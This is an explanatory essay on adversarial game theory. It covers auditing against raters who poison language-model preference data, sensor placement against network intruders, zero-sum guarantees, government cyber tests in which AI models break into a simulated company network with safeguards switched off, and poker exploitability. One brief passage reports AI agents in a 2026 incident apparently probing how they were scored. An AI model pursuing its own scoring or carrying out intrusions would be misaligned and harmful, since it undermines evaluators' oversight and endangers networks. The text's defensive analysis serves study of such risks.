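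The assumption that the attacker knows the audit plan is harder to carry over. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody will observe the whole plan, but they expect a policy that withstands a partial leak to hold up in milder conditions too. Korzhyk and colleagues give good reasons to expect this for a single attack on a single target. But a dishonest rater corrupts more than one item. Kim and colleagues cite work in which attackers shifted a model's outputs by poisoning 1–5% of its preference data, and other work in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough during earlier training. When an attack hits many targets at once, as these do, the best plan against an attacker who can see the plan often differs from the best plan against one who cannot.

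Deterrence is also weaker if an attacker has little to lose. In the airport illustration, an attacker who runs into a patrol loses 10, so coverage of 75% is enough to make an attack pointless. If the attacker lost nothing by being caught, an attack would be worth trying at any coverage below 100%. An anonymous rater who risks losing only an account is close to that position, so random audits would limit the damage without discouraging the attempt. The patrol model also assumes that whoever guards a target stops the attack, but a reviewer assigned to medical questions may read a harmful answer and miss the problem. To allow for this, an auditor can multiply coverage by the reviewer's detection rate, but has to estimate that rate against people who are trying to escape detection.

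Kim and colleagues list several practical obstacles themselves. To set the payoffs, auditors would need to know how much damage each corrupted rating causes, and raters may collude. Reviewers, weaker models and automatic tests all make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework yet covers them. In a longer version of the paper, they add that language models face a vast, open-ended range of tasks, where failures may be subtle or delayed and the payoffs can shift quickly. The airport police could write down ten targets and four numbers for each, but an audit plan that covers coding, medicine and law may omit some tasks, which would then get no reviewers.

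## Intruders in a computer network

In a patrol game, an attacker can strike one airport terminal without passing through another. An intruder in a computer network usually has to work in stages, because the valuable machines sit behind less valuable ones. Security analysts draw these stages as an *attack graph*. Each node is a foothold, such as control of one machine, and each edge is an exploitable weakness that leads from one foothold to the next. Each route from outside the network to a valuable machine is one possible attack.

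Rass, König and Schauer (2022), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, describe a network of three machines in which an intruder who controls the first can reach the third by eight routes. These routes make up the intruder's action space. The defender's action space consists of countermeasures such as patching software, switching off a service for a while or reinstalling a machine. In larger networks the number of routes can grow exponentially, and Rass and colleagues suggest listing the individual weaknesses instead.

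The intruder may not know which machines the defender is watching, and the defender may not know where the intruder is, or whether there is one at all. In the worst case, the defender cannot rule out any machine in the network as the intruder's location.

### What the intruder knows about the sensors

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) solve a game of this kind for attackers with three different levels of knowledge. The defender places a fixed number of sensors, at most one per node, on any nodes except the targets. A sensor always catches an intruder who passes through its node. The defender then leaves and comes back at a random time. While the defender is away, the intruder moves through the graph, choosing an edge at each node. The intruder's payoff is the probability of reaching a target before the defender returns.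 The defender wants to minimize this probability, so the game is zero-sum.

In the experiments, the intruder makes two moves per unit of time on average and the defender returns once. The next event is therefore a move with probability 2/3. If the intruder moves at rate λ and the defender returns at rate μ, an unguarded route with n edges succeeds with probability

(λ / (λ + μ))ⁿ.

A route with two edges succeeds 44.4% of the time and one with five edges only 13.2%.

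Working backwards from the targets gives the intruder's best response. Reaching a target is worth 1. Any other node is worth the probability that it has no sensor, times 2/3, times the value of the best node that comes after it. Linear programming can find all these values together. The three attackers do the same calculation with different beliefs about the sensors.

The first attacker sees where the sensors are, so the defender looks for the placement that leaves this attacker's best route as weak as possible. This is an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each possible sensor.

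The blind attacker has no information and treats every placement as equally likely. The defender works out which way this attacker will go and then tries every placement against it. With five sensors and 28 possible nodes, there are 98,280 placements.

The third attacker has formed a belief from reconnaissance, and the defender knows only how likely each possible belief is. A program draws many beliefs at random, computes the attacker's best response to each, and chooses the placement with the lowest average attacker success. By a standard inequality that Kouam and Rass use, 738 draws are enough to estimate the average for one placement to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. About 3,040 draws would give the same accuracy and confidence for all 98,280 placements at once.

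The best-informed attacker here knows more than the one in the patrol games, who had learned the odds but not the day's positions. Kouam and Rass also rule out mixed strategies for the defender, because they think network administrators need clear instructions and find random ones hard to carry out. This restriction hurts the defender in their example, a network with six nodes. An attack along either of two short routes, one through node B and one through node C, succeeds with probability 0.80 if that route is unguarded. An attack along a longer route through two other nodes succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender has one sensor.

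An attacker who sees the sensor takes a free short route and succeeds with probability 0.80. One who thinks the sensor is equally likely to be at any of the four intermediate nodes expects a short route to succeed with probability 3/4 × 0.80 = 0.60. Kouam and Rass compare these figures and report a 25% improvement for the defender. However, 0.60 is the true success rate only if the sensor is equally likely to be at each node. A defender who can predict which short route the attacker prefers will put the sensor there and stop the attack. Kouam and Rass also make this argument, but their example contains a slip. In it, an attacker who thinks B is slightly more likely to be guarded takes the route through B, although their formula makes the route through C the better choice. The argument works if the two letters are swapped.

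If the defender may randomise, it can toss a coin between B and C and keep the result secret, without having to predict anything. Each short route then succeeds with probability 0.40 and the long one with probability 0.35, so an attacker who cannot see the result has at most a 0.40 chance of success.

| Where the sensor is | What the attacker knows | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| At one fixed node | The node | 0.80 |
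| Equally likely at any of four nodes | The odds | 0.60 |
| At B or C, by coin toss | The odds | 0.40 |
| On the route the attacker prefers | Not the node; the defender predicts the route | 0 |

Kouam and Rass then test their methods on the attack graphs of two robots and a deliberately vulnerable web application. An AI tool produced the web application's graph.

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Entry points | Targets |
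|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA, a modular robot arm | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| MiR100, a mobile robot | 16 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Unguard, a web application | 33 | 57 | 1 | 5 |

On the mobile robot, the defender's best placement and the attacker's chance of success are the same at all three levels of knowledge. Many routes pass through a few bottlenecks, so at most nodes the attacker has only one sensible move, whatever it believes. With five sensors, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.025, compared with 0.167 if the defender guards the shortest path.

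The web application has four largely separate groups of routes, and no node lies on all of them. The attacker's best route now depends on its belief, and the three calculations give different sensor placements. Kouam and Rass plot separate results for the three attackers but describe them with a single range, from about 0.375 with one sensor to 0.09 with five. Guarding the shortest path with five sensors leaves the attacker at 0.275. For the robot arm, Kouam and Rass warn that the placement designed for an attacker who sees the sensors may do worse against one who has only beliefs about them, but they do not say by how much. They give a numerical gap between the levels only for the six-node illustration.

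These probabilities are averages over all the places where the intruder might already be, and they cover a single absence of the defender. If the intruder could try during ten absences, with an independent 9% chance each time, the chance of succeeding at least once would be 61%.

The estimates for the two less informed attackers also assume that these attackers do not anticipate the defender's choices. A blind attacker who realised that the defender had planned for its favourite route would choose another. The figure for the attacker who sees the sensors is safer, because it is an upper bound on what the other two can achieve against the same placement. Kouam and Rass use this to prove that a defender who plans for the right distribution of beliefs never does worse than one facing a fully informed attacker. They suggest that the defender could create those beliefs by planting false clues,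 but the proof no longer applies if the attacker recognises the clues as false.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's aims

So far the intruder has wanted exactly what the defender fears. Galinkin (2021), in *Information Security Games*, notes that defenders rarely know what an attacker wants, and that some researchers assume a zero-sum game because it lets them use powerful optimisation methods. Automated attackers may also have unfamiliar aims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that the AI agents in a July 2026 incident seemed mainly to want to learn how they were being scored, an aim that a defender planning for theft and sabotage would probably not have considered.

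Treating the game as zero-sum is convenient, but the better reason for doing so is that it limits the defender's expected loss. Rass and colleagues rely on the well-known result that a defender who plays the zero-sum solution has an expected loss no greater than the value of that game, whatever the attacker really wants.

1. Let aᵢⱼ be the defender's expected loss when defence i meets attack j. Solve the game as if the attacker wanted to make this loss as large as possible. The solution tells the defender to use each defence i with some probability pᵢ, and gives the game a value v.
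2. Against this mixture, every attack j costs the defender at most v on average, so Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ ≤ v. If some attack cost more, the attacker in the zero-sum game would choose it and get more than v, which contradicts the definition of the value.
3. The real attacker uses each attack j with some probability qⱼ, for whatever reason. The defender's expected loss is Σⱼ qⱼ(Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ). This is a weighted average of numbers that are all at most v, so it is at most v too.

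The proof does not use the attacker's payoffs, so the defender does not need to know them. As with the two filters, the attacker may know the probabilities pᵢ but must not know the draw, because the third step fails if the choice of attack depends on the draw.

### Where the guarantee stops

A defender who follows the zero-sum solution can waste effort on attacks that nobody wants to make. Suppose a defender can watch either the controls of a factory or its customer database, but not both. The defender loses 10 if the attacker targets unwatched controls, 4 if the attacker targets an unwatched database, and nothing if the targeted system is being watched. The zero-sum solution is to watch the controls 5/7 of the time, which gives an expected loss of about 2.86 whichever system the attacker chooses.

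If the attacker is a thief who only wants the database, the defender loses 2.86, as the zero-sum solution guarantees. But it spends 71% of its time watching a system that is in no danger, and it would lose nothing if it always watched the database. Against a saboteur, it would lose 10 by doing that. The zero-sum solution protects a defender from being wrong about what the attacker wants, but a defender with good evidence about this loses more than it needs to. The waste is greater if the countermeasures do harm, as when reinstalling a machine interrupts the service it provides.

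A more serious limit is that an unforeseen weakness would void the guarantee, just as an unknown third route would void the bound for the two filters. Rass and colleagues say their bound holds only while the attacker keeps to the listed actions.

Rass and colleagues use expert opinion to try to allow for unknown weaknesses. Their example has two defences and two kinds of attack, and six experts rate the risk that remains in each pairing as low, medium or high. Some experts leave pairings unrated, and for two of the four pairings the answers range from low to high. A program turns the answers for each pairing into a smooth curve, which extends beyond the worst rating. They interpret the part beyond that rating as the risk from unknown attacks. Its size depends on how pessimistic the experts were and how strongly the program smooths their answers, so it is not evidence about weaknesses that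 nobody has found.

The smoothing also affects the advice. The program first minimises the risk of the worst losses and uses smaller losses only to break ties. It recommends patching 87.5% of the time and switching off services the rest of the time. If the loss is instead the share of experts who answered "high", the same answers lead to patching only about 63% of the time. The program gives more weight to answers that are close together, and the experts largely agreed that switching off services works badly against one of the attacks. The guarantee still holds for the losses the defender entered, but with so few opinions those losses are uncertain.

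### When both sides have the wrong model

A defender can also correct its model during an attack. In 2017, security researchers at first took the NotPetya malware for ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion, but its makers had designed it to destroy data. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, use this case to motivate a method for players whose models of the network, or of each other, are wrong.

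The game has 64 servers. At each step the intruder either tries to compromise another server or waits, and the defender either carries on or restores the servers, which interrupts the service. The defender sees only security alerts, some of which ordinary users set off. The intruder sees everything, including the defender's past actions. This assumption is cautious and makes the game easier to solve, but computing an equilibrium still quickly becomes impractical as the number of servers grows.

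Each player starts with a *conjecture*, a set of candidate models with a probability for each. The true model may not be among them. At every step, the player does the following:

1. It observes what has happened and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
2. It draws one candidate according to these probabilities and treats it as true.
3. It looks a few steps ahead in that model, assuming that it will follow a simple fixed strategy afterwards, and takes the action that seems best.

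In one test, the candidates are two patterns of alerts. In the first, 5% of ordinary traffic sets off a high-priority alert, and in the second, 30% does. Each such alert from a user known to be harmless therefore makes the second pattern more likely.

Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the network stops changing, the probabilities concentrate on the candidates that best predict the observations. If the strategies also settle down, they reach a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, in which each player does the best it can, given its limited foresight and its best-fitting candidates. The strategies are not guaranteed to settle down, and the best-fitting candidate can still be wrong. In one simulation, every attempt to compromise a server succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates between 0 and 0.8, so it would underestimate the attacker however long it watched.

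The researchers also prove a bound on how far the strategy is from the best one, assuming that the conjecture correctly predicts the next few steps. With a lookahead of ℓ steps, the remaining error is at most 2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ) times the error of the simple strategy, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. For γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees an improvement only from 29 steps onwards, while the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps. The main evidence for the method therefore comes from the tests.

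In the simulations, the defender took five steps to identify which of two conjectures about how far ahead the attacker plans was right, and 18 steps to identify which of two possible numbers of users was right. When the number of users changed at every step, the defender's probabilities never settled. The defender did worse as its conjecture moved further from the truth.

The computation took 6.7 minutes to converge with two candidate attackers and 137.3 minutes with eight. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour, came close to an equilibrium after about 4,800 minutes. Hammar and colleagues caution that the two methods compute different kinds of equilibrium under different assumptions, so the times are not directly comparable.

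They also ran the method on a virtual copy of the network and compared it with Snort, a widely used program that detects and blocks suspicious traffic. Snort can be set to block only traffic that sets off high-priority alerts, or to block medium-priority traffic as well, which stops more attacks but also more ordinary users. The method blocked about as much attack traffic as Snort's stricter setting and about as little ordinary traffic as the milder one. It also adjusted when the pattern of alerts changed halfway through the test.

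The attacker in this comparison was much simpler than the one in the theory. It attacked at every step, chose its methods at random from a fixed list, and did not react to the defender. The test shows that the defender can adapt to changing traffic, but not how well it would do against an intruder that was also learning.

### Automated intruders

AI systems can now play the intruder far more skilfully. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the UK government, describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network's designers had worked through the likely threats, reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. The models had to find their own way in, with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

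OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a computer network in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the attempts it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Progress has been fast. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through an earlier, easier network, which the AI Security Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

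The models found routes that the designers had not planted. An attack graph based on the designers' review could have left those routes out, and any guarantee calculated from it would then not have covered them. However, a setup error gave the models a head start, so the results may overstate how easily they would have found a way in from the intended starting point.

Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network. In the formula that Kouam and Rass use, the defender therefore never returns, so μ is zero and every unguarded route is certain to succeed, however long it is. The models could take any number of steps and set off any number of alerts without being stopped. Their success rate on Zero Energy therefore does not estimate how often they would get through a network with hidden sensors and someone responding to the alarms.

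## Poker programs and the opponent who could beat them

The attack graphs in the network games had at most 33 nodes, so a computer could find the intruder's best response exactly. Poker is far too large for that, but in other ways it is easier than network defence, because the rules list every move and chance event, and the two-player game is zero-sum. Researchers can study hidden information in a very large game without having to guess what the attacker wants. Poker has therefore become the standard test for programs that face an opponent with hidden information, and it shows how badly a tester can underestimate the worst attack.

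### Private cards and bluffs

Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker from 1950, uses three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and gets one card that the other can't see. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the chip they put in, or calls by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. After a check, the second player may bet.

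Suppose the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet. If the first player bets only with the King, the second player should always fold, and the first player earns very little with the King. If the first player bets with every King and every Jack, calling wins half the time, so the second player should call. Now suppose the first player bets with every King and a third of the Jacks. After a bet, the chance that the first player holds the Jack is (1/3) / (1 + 1/3), or 1/4. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so the second player does equally badly either way. Bluffing with only some of the Jacks is a mixed strategy, and it keeps the bet from revealing the first player's card.

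A player's card is like the secret draw of a filter, and the player's betting habits are like the published odds. But in poker, every bet reveals something about the card. What it reveals depends on the opponent's strategy, which depends on what the opponent expects the player to infer.

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five public cards are dealt in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each stage. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of every bet. In the no-limit version, a player may bet any number of chips up to their whole stack, so the game has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in the limit version (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*). A program called Cepheus essentially solved the limit version in 2015. Its strategy fills 11 terabytes and took more than 900 years of processor time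 to compute (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*).

### Learning from regret

Cepheus and most other strong poker programs of its time used a method called *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR. It builds on a simple rule for repeated games, *regret matching*. After each round, a player adds the regret for each action (how much better it would have done) to that action's running total. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero:

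next probability of a = R⁺(a) / Σ_b R⁺(b),

where R⁺(a) is the summed regret of action a, or zero if that sum is negative. If no total is positive, the rule allows any choice, and programs usually give every action the same probability.

In the two-filter example, attacker and defender both start by choosing evenly.

In round 1, the attack succeeds with probability 0.45. It would have succeeded with probability 0.5 by route 1 and 0.4 by route 2, so the attacker's regrets are 0.05 for route 1 and −0.05 for route 2. Against filter A it would have succeeded with probability 0.4, and against filter B with probability 0.5, so the defender's regrets are 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B.

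**Round 2.** Each player has only one positive regret, so the attacker takes route 1 and the defender uses A. The attack succeeds with probability 0.2. Route 2 would have succeeded with probability 0.6, so the attacker's total regret for route 2 rises by 0.4. Its totals are now 0.05 for route 1 and 0.35 for route 2, so in the next round it plays them with probabilities 1/8 and 7/8. The defender's total regret stays at 0.05 for A and falls to −0.65 for B, so it keeps using A.

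The attacker has moved from an even split to route 1 and then most of the way to route 2, and both players will keep changing their strategies. According to *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019), the current strategy never settles in most versions of CFR. The average over all rounds approaches equilibrium instead. After four rounds, the attacker has taken route 1 with an average probability of 0.41, close to the equilibrium value of 0.4. The defender has used A with an average probability of 0.88, still far from the equilibrium value of 0.6.

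The first two rounds illustrate why the average strategies improve. The attack succeeded with an average probability of 0.325. The attacker's largest summed regret is 0.35, or 0.175 per round, so the best fixed route would have averaged 0.325 + 0.175 = 0.50. That route has the same success probability against the defender's average strategy, which uses A three quarters of the time. The defender's regret is 0.025 per round, so the best fixed filter would have held the attacker's average strategy to 0.325 − 0.025 = 0.30. The value of the game lies between 0.30 and 0.50, and the gap of 0.20 is the sum of the two average regrets. If both average regrets shrink towards zero, the gap closes and both average strategies approach optimal play.

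Regret matching guarantees that each player's average regret shrinks. After T rounds, it is at most Δ√n / √T, where Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs and n is the number of actions (Gibson, 2013, *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*). For the two filters, Δ is 0.6 and n is 2, so 7,200 rounds are enough to bring each player's average regret down to 0.01, though the method usually needs far fewer.

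### From a single choice to a whole game

Regret matching needs a running total for every plan a player could follow, and poker has too many plans for that. The second player in Kuhn poker already has 64, because they choose between two actions in each of six information sets (three cards, each after a check or a bet). CFR runs regret matching separately in each information set, so it needs only 12 totals for this player, two per set.

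To do this, it needs a way to value an action in the middle of the game. The *counterfactual value* of an information set is

v(I) = Σ_h (probability that chance and the opponent bring the game to h) × (player's expected payoff from h onwards),

where h runs over the situations in the set. The formula leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier moves, as if the player had deliberately steered towards this point. Without that, a player who rarely enters a situation would learn little about how to act there.

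In the first iteration, when everyone chooses evenly, the second player again has the Queen and faces a bet. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6, and the first player bets half the time, so the game reaches this point with probability 1/12 against a Jack and 1/12 against a King. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, so its counterfactual value is 0. Folding loses one chip in both cases, so its value is −1/6. The current even mixture is worth −1/12. The regret for calling is therefore +1/12 and the regret for folding is −1/12, so in the next iteration this player always calls. As the first player learns to bluff less often, calling will start to do worse.

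The complete method repeats these steps:

1. In every information set, compute the counterfactual value of each action and of the current mixture.
2. Add the differences to the summed regrets.
3. Set new probabilities by regret matching.
4. Add the current probabilities to a running average, weighted by how likely the player's own strategy is to reach that information set.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) explains that the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets in the separate information sets. So if each of those regrets becomes small, the regret for the whole game does too, and the argument from the two filters applies to the average strategy.

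### Where the guarantee fails

The argument works because the attacker's average gain equals the defender's average loss. That isn't true in general-sum games, where the average strategy can be bad even when no player has any regret. Gibson proves this with a small game similar to the following one. Two players each choose left or right, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The first player also has a safe option worth 0.6 whatever the other does. Suppose they alternate between both choosing left and both choosing right. Each gets 1 every round, and no fixed choice would have done better. But the first player's average strategy, half left and half right, earns only 0.5 against any opponent, less than the safe option. The players did well because they coordinated from round to round, and their average strategies don't preserve that coordination.

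If the game is nearly zero-sum, the damage is limited. Gibson shows that if the sum of the two players' payoffs always lies between −δ and δ, and each player's average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2(ε + δ) by switching away from the average strategy. When success by route 2 is worth twice as much to the attacker as success by route 1, δ is 0.6 and the bound is at least 1.2. That is more than either player could gain by switching, so the bound guarantees nothing. If route 2 is worth only 5% more, δ is 0.03, and the bound of about 0.06 is useful.

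CFR can still work well without a guarantee. Gibson used it to build a program for three-player hold'em, where the zero-sum argument does not apply, and won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. He also proved that, under certain conditions, CFR stops playing actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponents do. Avoiding these actions may be enough to beat other programs, but it does not limit how much the best opponent could win. A defender who runs CFR on a general-sum security game should check the result against a best response instead of assuming it is close to equilibrium.

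### Making the game smaller

Kuhn poker requires only 12 numbers, but no-limit hold'em requires impossibly many. Until about 2017, the best programs instead solved an *abstraction*, a smaller game that stands in for the real one. Moravčík and colleagues describe this as reducing 10¹⁶⁰ situations to about 10¹⁴.

The designers shrank the game in two ways. *Card abstraction* groups hands of similar strength and potential, and the program must play every hand in a group the same way. *Bet abstraction* keeps only a handful of bet sizes, such as a bet equal to the pot and a bet of all the player's chips ("all in"). CFR then finds a near-equilibrium of the smaller game.

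A real opponent can bet any amount, so the program also needs a *translation* rule that turns each real bet into one in the smaller game. Hard translation always picks the most similar bet. Soft translation chooses at random between the neighbouring bet sizes, with closer ones more likely.

Translation can lose the program many chips. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the abstraction contains only a bet of 100 and a far larger all-in bet, and the opponent bets 250. Hard translation treats this as a bet of 100. A player who calls a bet of 100 needs to win at least 33% of the time to break even, but one who calls 250 needs almost 42%. With a hand that wins 38% of the time, the program calculates that calling gains 14 chips on average, when it actually loses 22. An opponent who knows which sizes are missing can exploit this repeatedly. Leaving out a bet size is like overlooking a third route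 past the two filters, except that the tester leaves out the bet size on purpose.

### A cheap attacker

Lisý and Bowling built an approximate attacker, *local best response*, to estimate how exploitable these shortcuts make a program without having to compute an exact best response. As in the definition of exploitability, the attacker is given the way the program would play any hand but does not see the program's cards.

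There are 1,326 possible two-card hands. Local best response keeps a probability for each of them. It starts by ruling out hands that contain its own cards and treating the remaining 1,225 as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, it applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of hand h ∝ old probability of h × probability that the program acts this way with h.

If the program would make a certain bet with 80% of its pairs of aces and 10% of its weak hands, then seeing that bet makes each pair of aces eight times more likely, relative to each weak hand, than it was before the bet. The attacker can easily store a probability for each of the 1,326 possible hands, so it needs no abstraction and its belief about the program's cards is always exactly right.

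Choosing an action is harder, and here the attacker cuts a corner by looking only one step ahead. It assumes that after its next action the program may fold, but that otherwise nobody will bet again. If the pot is P and there is no bet to match, a bet of a chips is then worth

f × P + (1 − f) × (w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a),

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't.

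Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the attacker's hand wins 35% of the time, so checking is worth 35 chips. If the attacker bets 100, the program folds 60% of the time, and when it calls, the attacker wins only 20% of the time. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44 chips, so the attacker bluffs.

The attacker makes mistakes because its assumption about later betting is false. But it still plays legal poker, so if the test is long enough to average out the luck of the cards, the attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The players also swap seats, which makes the value of the game zero, so the program's whole loss counts as exploitability.

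Lisý and Bowling first tried their attacker, local best response, on a player who always calls. The best response to this player waits until all the cards are out and then goes all in whenever it is more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34, because it went all in as soon as it was ahead and sometimes fell behind later. When they made it only check and call in the first two betting rounds, it won 49. When it could only fold or call, it won nothing.

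### Close matches and large losses

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, none of the three best no-limit programs beat another by more than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used for all poker results from here on. For comparison, a strong professional wins about 50, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. By the standard of the competition, the three programs were almost equally good.

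Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, and two versions of Hyperborean, an earlier entry from the University of Alberta. They also tested a program that played with half the usual stack and had no card abstraction but a very coarse bet abstraction. The table gives the attacker's winnings.

| Program | 56 bet sizes, from the first round | Pot and all-in bets only, from the third round | 56 bet sizes, from the third round |
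|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No card abstraction | 1,607 | −536 | 2,403 |

After allowing for luck, the researchers could be confident that each of the four competition programs was exploitable for more than 3,180. A program that folded every hand would have lost less than a quarter as much. Matches had not revealed this because each program played a fixed strategy and did not look for its opponent's weaknesses. Match results were also a poor guide to which program was safer, as Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to the attacker.

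A tester who had tried only the first kind of attack would have reported a loss of 763 for Slumbot, roughly what it would lose by folding every hand. The same attacker won about five times as much when it waited until the third round. More options did not always help the attacker, which won less against Slumbot with 56 bet sizes than with two. A true best response would ignore any option that did not help, but this attacker picks whatever looks best one step ahead, so an extra option can lead it to make a bad bet.

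The results also suggest that card abstraction, rather than bet abstraction, was the main cause of the losses. Pot-sized and all-in bets are almost always part of the smaller game, so the programs did not need to translate them. The four competition programs still lost between 2,597 and 4,040 to those bets alone.

The fifth program had the opposite problem. It could tell every hand apart, but its bet abstraction included only some bet sizes. The researchers could compute a full best response within that abstraction, and it won only 90. That figure was exact, but real opponents are not limited to those bet sizes. With hard translation, the program lost 2,403 to an attacker who could use others. With just the smallest legal bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all in, the attacker still won 1,849. Soft translation reduced the loss from 2,403 to about 1,981.

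Against this same program, local best response lost 536 when it was limited to the bets in the abstraction, even though it had full access to the program's strategy. The program was exploitable for 90 with those bets and for at least 2,403 with others, but a tester who saw only the loss might have thought it safe. A losing attack gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, because anyone can at least break even, averaged over both seats, by playing the equilibrium strategy.

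### Solving the game during play

Lisý and Bowling concluded that abstraction-based programs could not get much closer to equilibrium without a major change of method. Soon afterwards, Moravčík and colleagues presented DeepStack, which solves the next part of the game each time it has to act instead of working out a complete strategy in advance. It starts from the actual cards and bets on the table, so it does not need to translate the opponent's bet. A neural network estimates the value of everything beyond a certain depth. DeepStack beat professional players by a statistically significant margin over 44,000 hands.

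Solving part of a game on its own is risky when information is hidden. In the two-filter example, an attacker who firmly believes that the defender uses A 60% of the time finds both routes equally good, so it could take route 1 every time. A defender who noticed could then switch to A permanently and cut the attacker's success from 0.44 to 0.2. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows the same problem in a coin-matching game. A fixed belief about the opponent's past moves can make a player highly exploitable, even if the belief comes from a perfect equilibrium.

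The usual remedy is to add an imaginary choice to the part being solved. For each hand, the opponent may either play on or stop and take the amount that a best response would have earned against the old strategy. The opponent would play on with any hand that earned more than this against the new strategy, so solving the enlarged game favours strategies that don't allow it. If the solver uses these exact amounts and finds an equilibrium of the enlarged game, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. Practical programs often have to estimate the amounts, which weakens the guarantee. DeepStack uses a related method. It stores what the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand, rather than an estimate of which hand the opponent has.

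DeepStack still uses some bet abstraction. When it looks ahead, it considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all in, so that it can act within a few seconds. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates their proof that the program comes close to equilibrium.

Local best response lost more than 350 to DeepStack, after winning more than 3,000 from every older competition program it had faced. This suggests that DeepStack is much harder to exploit than those programs. The result doesn't show how much harder, because local best response had also lost 536 to a program with a serious weakness.

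### Poker programs in 2025 and 2026

Programs have since become much stronger, and training them takes less computing. Slumbot won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that computes its strategy during play, beat Slumbot by 194 over 150,000 hands. Libratus, one of the first programs to beat top professionals, needed more than 15 million processor-hours. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) trained a program for 63 hours on four graphics cards, and it beat Slumbot by 33, give or take 19, without searching during play.

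General-purpose language models are weaker, though improving quickly. GPT-5.3, the best model that Provost and colleagues tested, lost 160 to GTO Wizard AI, while the much older GPT-4 lost 1,362. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by mixing up whether they were of the same suit. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave three newer or similar models a library of rules written by expert players, and software that picked out the relevant rules for each decision. The models' losses fell from 132–204 to 57–87. All three lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did.

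All of these results come from matches, and a match against a program close to equilibrium does not expose a player who uses sensible actions with the wrong frequencies. For example, an attacker who always takes route 1 does as well against the 60/40 defender as an optimal attacker, although that attacker would be easy to stop. Provost and colleagues say their own benchmark has this limit, since it only detects actions that lose chips against a perfect opponent. They suspect that language models are highly exploitable because the models hardly randomise, so their bets give away their cards. They also describe GTO Wizard AI as having close to zero exploitability, but their benchmark does not measure exploitability.

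Researchers can still compute exact exploitability only for smaller games. Fan and Farina computed it for games with up to 52 million information sets, but had to rely on matches for hold'em. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for training and testing programs, reports exploitability for Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc poker, but only match results for hold'em. For larger games, researchers can train an attacker against a frozen copy of the program, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, but this too gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

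Researchers have also begun to measure how much an opponent can win without knowing the strategy in advance. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a program to adapt to weak players and reports its winnings as a share of the most a fully informed opponent could win from them. The program's position is closer to that of someone attacking a hidden defence. So far, this comparison is possible only where that maximum can be computed, as in Kuhn and Leduc poker.

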